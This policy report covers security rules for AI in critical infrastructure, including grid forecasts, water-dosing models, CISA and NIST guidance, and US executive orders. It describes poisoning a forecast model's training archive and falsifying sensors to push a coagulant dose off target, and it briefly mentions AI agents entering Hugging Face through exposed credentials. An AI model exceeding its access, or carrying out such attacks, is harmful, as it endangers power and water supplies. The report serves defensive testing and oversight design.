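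If a forecast that was too low could cause a blackout, an Australian grid operator would struggle to justify leaving that risk out of the programme. Neither the cause (a stolen login, a poisoned archive or drift) nor the six-hour delay before the harm would matter much. Reasonable steps might include comparing the vendor's forecast with a simpler one and keeping more power stations ready when the two disagree. These steps would reduce the harm from all three attacks in the example, unless the attacker had corrupted both forecasts.

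The duty's weakness is its breadth, which leaves the operator to judge what is reasonably practicable. For cybersecurity, the operator must also comply with one of several listed frameworks, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and these consist largely of conventional controls. Gilbert + Tobin thought Australia might eventually add NIST's AI framework or an equivalent to the list. NIST's AI framework sets no minimum standard for security either, so operators would still have to judge how much resistance to poisoning is enough.

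### Is AI just software?

Some security specialists think that operators need no separate rules for AI. They argue that a model is a file that runs on a server and exchanges data through accounts and network connections, all of which operators already know how to protect. ENISA takes a more cautious version of this view, that general software standards can reduce some AI risks if there is guidance on how to apply them.

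Ordinary security failures, such as exposed credentials, helped OpenAI's agents get into Hugging Face. Few organisations in the SANS Institute's 2025 survey had advanced controls on remote access. A small utility with a limited budget would probably reduce its risk more by fixing its remote access than by paying specialists to attack its forecasting model. Rules that name particular AI attacks can also become outdated quickly, as happened with frameworks written before agents became common.

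The opposing argument is that a model can do harm even when every conventional control works. In the example, the weather company sends its archive over an authenticated connection, an authorised process retrains the model, and the vendor signs the new file. All the audit records are correct, and the forecast is still wrong on cold evenings. A vendor can patch a known flaw in ordinary software, and the operator can check that the patch is installed, but removing something that a model has learned is much less certain.

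Whether existing controls are enough depends on the attack. They are the right response when the attacker has to break in or exceed a permission, for instance by stealing a login, replacing a model file or using a vendor's remote connection. Limits on what an AI agent may do are also a familiar kind of access control. These controls are not enough when the attacker uses a channel that is supposed to be open, such as weather data, sensor readings, shared training records or the text of a maintenance ticket. The operator then also needs to check whether the content is plausible and test how the model behaves when the content is false.

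Those who think existing controls are enough usually add "if operators apply them", but the CIP standards don't require the American grid operator in the example to apply any of these controls to the forecast. A regulator could extend ordinary access and change controls to advisory models without deciding whether AI needs special rules, perhaps by covering any system whose error could cause an outage within a day. However, that would cover many more systems. If covered systems still could not run in the cloud, some operators might have to give up a forecast that is usually better than their previous one.

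## Guidance and proposals for AI in control systems

The guidance that CISA and eight partner agencies published in December 2025 fits AI in control systems better than any of the rules above, but its disclaimer states that following it is voluntary. A regulator or a contract could still make it binding, which would fill some of the gaps in existing rules if the advice were precise enough for an inspector to check.

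### Four principles from nine agencies

The guidance rests on four principles. Operators should:

- understand the risks of AI and train their staff in them;
- consider whether AI suits the task;
- set up governance, testing and clear responsibilities;
- build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

CISA advises operators to check whether an established technology would do the job before they turn to AI. For a pump that already runs well on a simple control program, this check may be the cheapest security measure in the document.

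The more concrete advice varies in how well an inspector could test it:

| Advice | What an inspector could check | What the guidance leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Push data out of the control network | Whether an outside system can open a connection inward | How a model that controls equipment should send its settings back |
| Keep a fallback to conventional control | Whether the older program still works | How quickly it must take over, and for how long |
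| Return to conventional control when the AI performs badly | Whether the operator has set a threshold | Where the threshold should be |
| Limit AI's active control without a person involved | Whether anyone approves changes | Which changes need approval |
| Test on separate equipment before using the live plant | Whether test records exist | What kind of attacker the test should include |
| Log the AI's inputs and outputs under its own identity | Whether the logs are complete | How long to keep them |

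The network advice is the easiest to test, because an engineer can try to connect from outside. The advice on human involvement is vaguer. If a model only makes recommendations, CISA suggests putting them through the plant's existing process for approving changes. If a model controls equipment directly, CISA warns that problems can escalate before operators notice, so it advises operators to add points where a person has to step in, triggered for example by a safety threshold or a separate sensor.

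The guidance has one worked example with numbers, in which a fictional company wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The company aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and to improve the equipment's overall effectiveness by 10%. Data collection must use no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth. None of these numbers concerns attacks. The security requirements are to protect the data in transit and in storage and to log any access or changes. False alarms should be "rare", but the example gives no figure. The example mentions only one risk, that the company might replace equipment too early. An attacker would probably prefer the opposite error, where the model gives no warning while the generator wears out.

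The agencies acknowledge that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office IT, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial sites. They point to three documents from ETSI, a European standards body, but leave operators to judge how well these apply to a plant.

Contributors to the guidance included BP, some unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations, and five companies that sell security or network products (Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks). Much of its advice, such as monitoring networks and detecting anomalies, describes what those five companies sell. That doesn't make the advice wrong, and some of the most useful parts, such as keeping the old control program, need no new product.

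### NIST's plans for two profiles

NIST plans to address the same topics in a profile, a version of a framework adapted to one sector or use. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page concept note dated 7 April, announces a profile of the AI Risk Management Framework for infrastructure. The profile is meant to emphasise adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack) at every stage of a system's life, address the need for deterministic behaviour and fail-safe operation, and offer "measurable steps". The note contains no tests or thresholds and gives no date for a draft.

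Fail-safe operation should be the easiest of these promises to test, because an engineer can switch off the AI and watch what the plant does. Deterministic behaviour, where the same input always produces the same output, helps investigators reproduce a failure. But it also helps an attacker who has found a harmful input on a copy of the model, because the same input will work at the plant.

Some of the note's examples are ambitious. One is a plant monitoring system that is hardened against adversarial input and checked for conditions outside the range in which it has proved reliable. Another is a system that keeps a process stable and has "verifiable performance guarantees". Existing guarantees against attack mostly cover small changes to a model's input, so NIST would have to explain what a guarantee means when an attacker controls a sensor.

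NIST aims to promote AI adoption as well as safety. Sheh and Stanley present the profile as part of a strategy for American technology leadership, and hope it will give infrastructure operators more confidence to deploy AI agents.

A second profile is further along but less specific to infrastructure. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI in all sectors. NIST published this "Cyber AI Profile" (IR 8596) as a preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It planned to use them in an "initial public draft", which is still an early stage. The profile covers securing AI systems, using AI to defend networks, and withstanding attackers who use AI. Only the first of these deals with attacks on a utility's own models.

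The Cyber AI Profile is voluntary, but it could reach operators through existing rules. Australia, for example, lists the Cybersecurity Framework as one its operators may follow, so its regulator could point to the profile without a new law on AI. Megas and colleagues also mention control overlays that NIST is developing to help organisations choose the most important security controls for AI systems. Inspectors would probably find these overlays more useful than a list of desired outcomes.

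### Proposals to Congress and the administration

The OT Cyber Coalition based its November 2026 report on four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure, government and cybersecurity. The report's 18 recommendations cover basic security, AI-enabled defences for industrial systems, and resilience during disruptions. According to The IT Nerd, the coalition wants stronger requirements for secure product design, protection for old equipment that nobody can patch, and better funding for operators that cannot afford security.

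The coalition worries mainly about attackers who use AI, but some of its proposals would also help against attacks on operators' own AI, because a plant that can run without its computers doesn't depend on its AI model. The coalition represents companies that sell industrial security products and would benefit from stricter requirements and from funding to meet them.

In their Carnegie paper, Pendleton and colleagues want federal and state governments and companies to act now, before safeguards become more expensive. They also think the boom in AI investment can absorb the added cost. That may be true of the companies building large models and data centres, but little of their money reaches local water utilities.

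Kolasky, one of the three Carnegie researchers, calls in *From Code to Concrete* for stress tests of the systems that AI depends on, to make sure that one failure doesn't cause a widespread outage. A group of utilities could try this by disconnecting from a shared cloud service for a day and recording which of them kept working. Kolasky is also a senior vice president at Exiger, which sells tools for managing supply-chain risk, so he has a commercial interest in greater attention to these dependencies.

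If Congress decides to regulate, Sledjeski's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* proposes setting priorities by the risk to "national critical functions", the services whose loss would seriously harm the country. Regulators would adapt existing cybersecurity practices to AI and work closely with the federal agency responsible for each sector. Sledjeski works for MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government and could expect to do some of the analysis such rules would need.

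The CIP standards exclude a demand forecast because its errors take hours to do harm. Ranking systems by consequence would avoid this weakness, since a forecasting system whose errors could black out a region would rank high. But one town's dosing model would rank near the bottom, even if 500 other towns used the same model. To account for common-mode failure, a regulator would have to rank the shared model as well as each plant that uses it.

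### What US executive orders ask of operators

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), President Trump's main 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity, gives tasks to federal agencies but none to private or municipal operators. The order, which Trump signed on 2 June, gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives for civilian federal systems. It also required CISA to help local utilities and others get cybersecurity tools more easily, including advanced AI models where appropriate.

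The order also directed the Treasury and other agencies to form a voluntary clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. Gold Eagle, which seems to be this clearinghouse, has begun collecting and prioritising reports from several sectors, according to CDO Magazine. The clearinghouse should help more with flaws in widely used software libraries than with a poisoned forecasting model.

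The law firm Alston & Bird's summary, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, describes the order as favouring voluntary cooperation over mandates. Orton (2026) argues in *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation* that the order could still reshape funding and security standards for the most vulnerable services.

Other federal documents from 2026 take a similar approach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) reports that the administration promised in its March strategy to avoid "costly checklist[s]" and reduce the burden of compliance. In September the administration issued another AI order and an industry accord. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working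 with AI companies instead of regulating them. In late November, the White House release *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a coordinated effort that includes modernising federal systems.

CISA's binding directives apply only to federal agencies. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that the OT Cyber Coalition asked for a new directive on operational technology in October 2026. Civilian agencies use more than 8,000 buildings, many with their own power, water and access-control systems. A directive might set an example for utilities, but it would not apply to them. It might not change much in the agencies either. Starks (2026), in *Here’s how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*, reports that government auditors found agencies had not taken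 security steps for operational technology that were already mandatory.

### An illustration: a testable duty for a dosing model

If a rule requires a water company to "ensure appropriate robustness", an inspector has nothing to measure. The requirement below illustrates what a testable version might look like. All its numbers are invented.

A model sets the coagulant dose every five minutes, using five sensors. The plant's filters can handle 30 minutes of badly dosed water. A charge meter just after the dosing point measures the electrical charge on the particles, which shows whether the water has received enough coagulant. The model does not use this meter, which has its own connection to the controller.

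| Part of the duty | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Can falsify any two of the five sensors for 24 hours, has a copy of the model and knows every check, but cannot alter the controller or the charge meter |
| Permitted actions | The model may set a dose from 10 to 40 milligrams per litre and change it by at most 2 milligrams every five minutes; the controller enforces both limits |
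| Test | Outside specialists spend ten days on a simulator, looking for false readings that push the dose more than 20% away from the correct one in calm weather, storms and algae blooms |
| Fallback time | In every attack, the plant returns to a safe dose within 15 minutes of leaving the 20% range |
| Evidence | The model's hash, the false readings, the simulator's logs and timings from drills at the real plant |
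| Retesting | After any change to the model (including retraining), the sensors, the limits or the fallback; after publication of a relevant new attack; and at least once a year |

Suppose the correct dose is 30 milligrams per litre. The specialists falsify the turbidity reading so that muddy water looks clear, and the model lowers the dose to 28, 26, 24 and then 22. A dose of 24 is exactly 20% too low, so the 15 minutes start only when the dose reaches 22. The charge meter needs five minutes to raise an alarm. If the controller switches to the fallback automatically within a minute, the dose is out of range for at most six minutes and the plant passes. If an operator has to check the alarm, phone a supervisor and make the switch by hand, that might take another 12 minutes, and the plant would fail at 17 minutes.

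The fallback must not depend on the readings that the attacker has falsified. It could hold the last dose that a laboratory test confirmed, but that dose may be wrong if a storm has arrived since. Operators at Hwaseong once needed more than half an hour to adjust to a sudden change, and the filters in this example cannot cope for that long. Testing the fallback under storm conditions would reveal the problem. The company might then have to buy a faster laboratory test or stop taking in river water until it knows the right dose.

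In a stricter and simpler version of the test, the tester could take over the model's output completely and send the worst doses the controller allows. This would require no copy of the model and no skill in attacking AI. Like the test of a fixed cap on pump speed, it would cover a harmful dose from any cause and stay valid after retraining. The company would still need to check separately that false readings cannot make the fallback respond wrongly.

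Passing either version of the test would show that the plant can contain a bad dose, but not that the model resists attack. The result also depends on the 20% range. The plant could pass even if an attacker kept the dose 19% too low for weeks, so engineers would have to choose a range that is harmless for as long as an attack could last.

### The cost for small utilities

Small utilities may not have the staff or money for even this one test. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, based on a 2024 workshop, found that differences in resources affect how operators adopt AI and manage its risks. It called for more money, data and staff for operators with fewer resources. CyberScoop reports that many power and water operators are already losing skilled workers to retirement. These workers are often best able to tell that a dose looks wrong.

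Old equipment makes the problem worse. John Strand, a security company owner quoted in The IT Nerd, calls the recommendations in the coalition's report great advice that the industry needed 15 or 20 years ago. But many old systems are hard to replace, and operators cannot isolate some of them from the network without causing serious problems. In the dosing example, an old controller might be unable to limit how fast the dose changes, so the utility would have to replace it before taking the test.

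Critical infrastructure also has more urgent security problems to fix. Greig reports recent cyberattacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices were connected to the internet when they should not have been, and had default passwords or no password.

Strict rules could also delay useful AI. A plant that waits two years for approval misses out on the chemical savings that K-water reports, and its staff may respond more slowly when a storm muddies the river. A slower response can make the water less safe, though it is hard to say by how much.

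The cost of testing would favour large vendors. If testing one version of a dosing model costs $100,000 (another invented figure), a vendor with 200 customers can recover it by charging each $500. A vendor with four customers would have to charge each $25,000. Small vendors might leave the market. More utilities would then end up with the same model, so a rule meant to make each plant safer could increase the risk that many fail together.

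A government laboratory or an industry association could reduce the cost of testing by attacking each product once and publishing the results, so that small vendors would not have to pay for their own tests. Each plant would still have to check its own limits and practise its own fallback, but this mostly takes staff time, and the simpler version of the dosing test needs no AI specialists.

Federal help for this kind of work is uncertain. The grant review in the White House order concerns funding for applicants developing AI tools to find vulnerabilities, which would not obviously pay for a charge meter or a night-time drill. A separate order on cybercrime told CISA to give state and local partners training and technical help. But according to EDUCAUSE's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy*, the administration had not detailed how CISA would do this with its limited capacity.

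A utility that cannot afford any of this could still use the model to recommend doses and have an operator set them. It would lose some of the speed that makes automatic dosing attractive, and the operator could still accept a bad recommendation. But the operator would practise dosing the water every day, so the plant could fall back on manual dosing.
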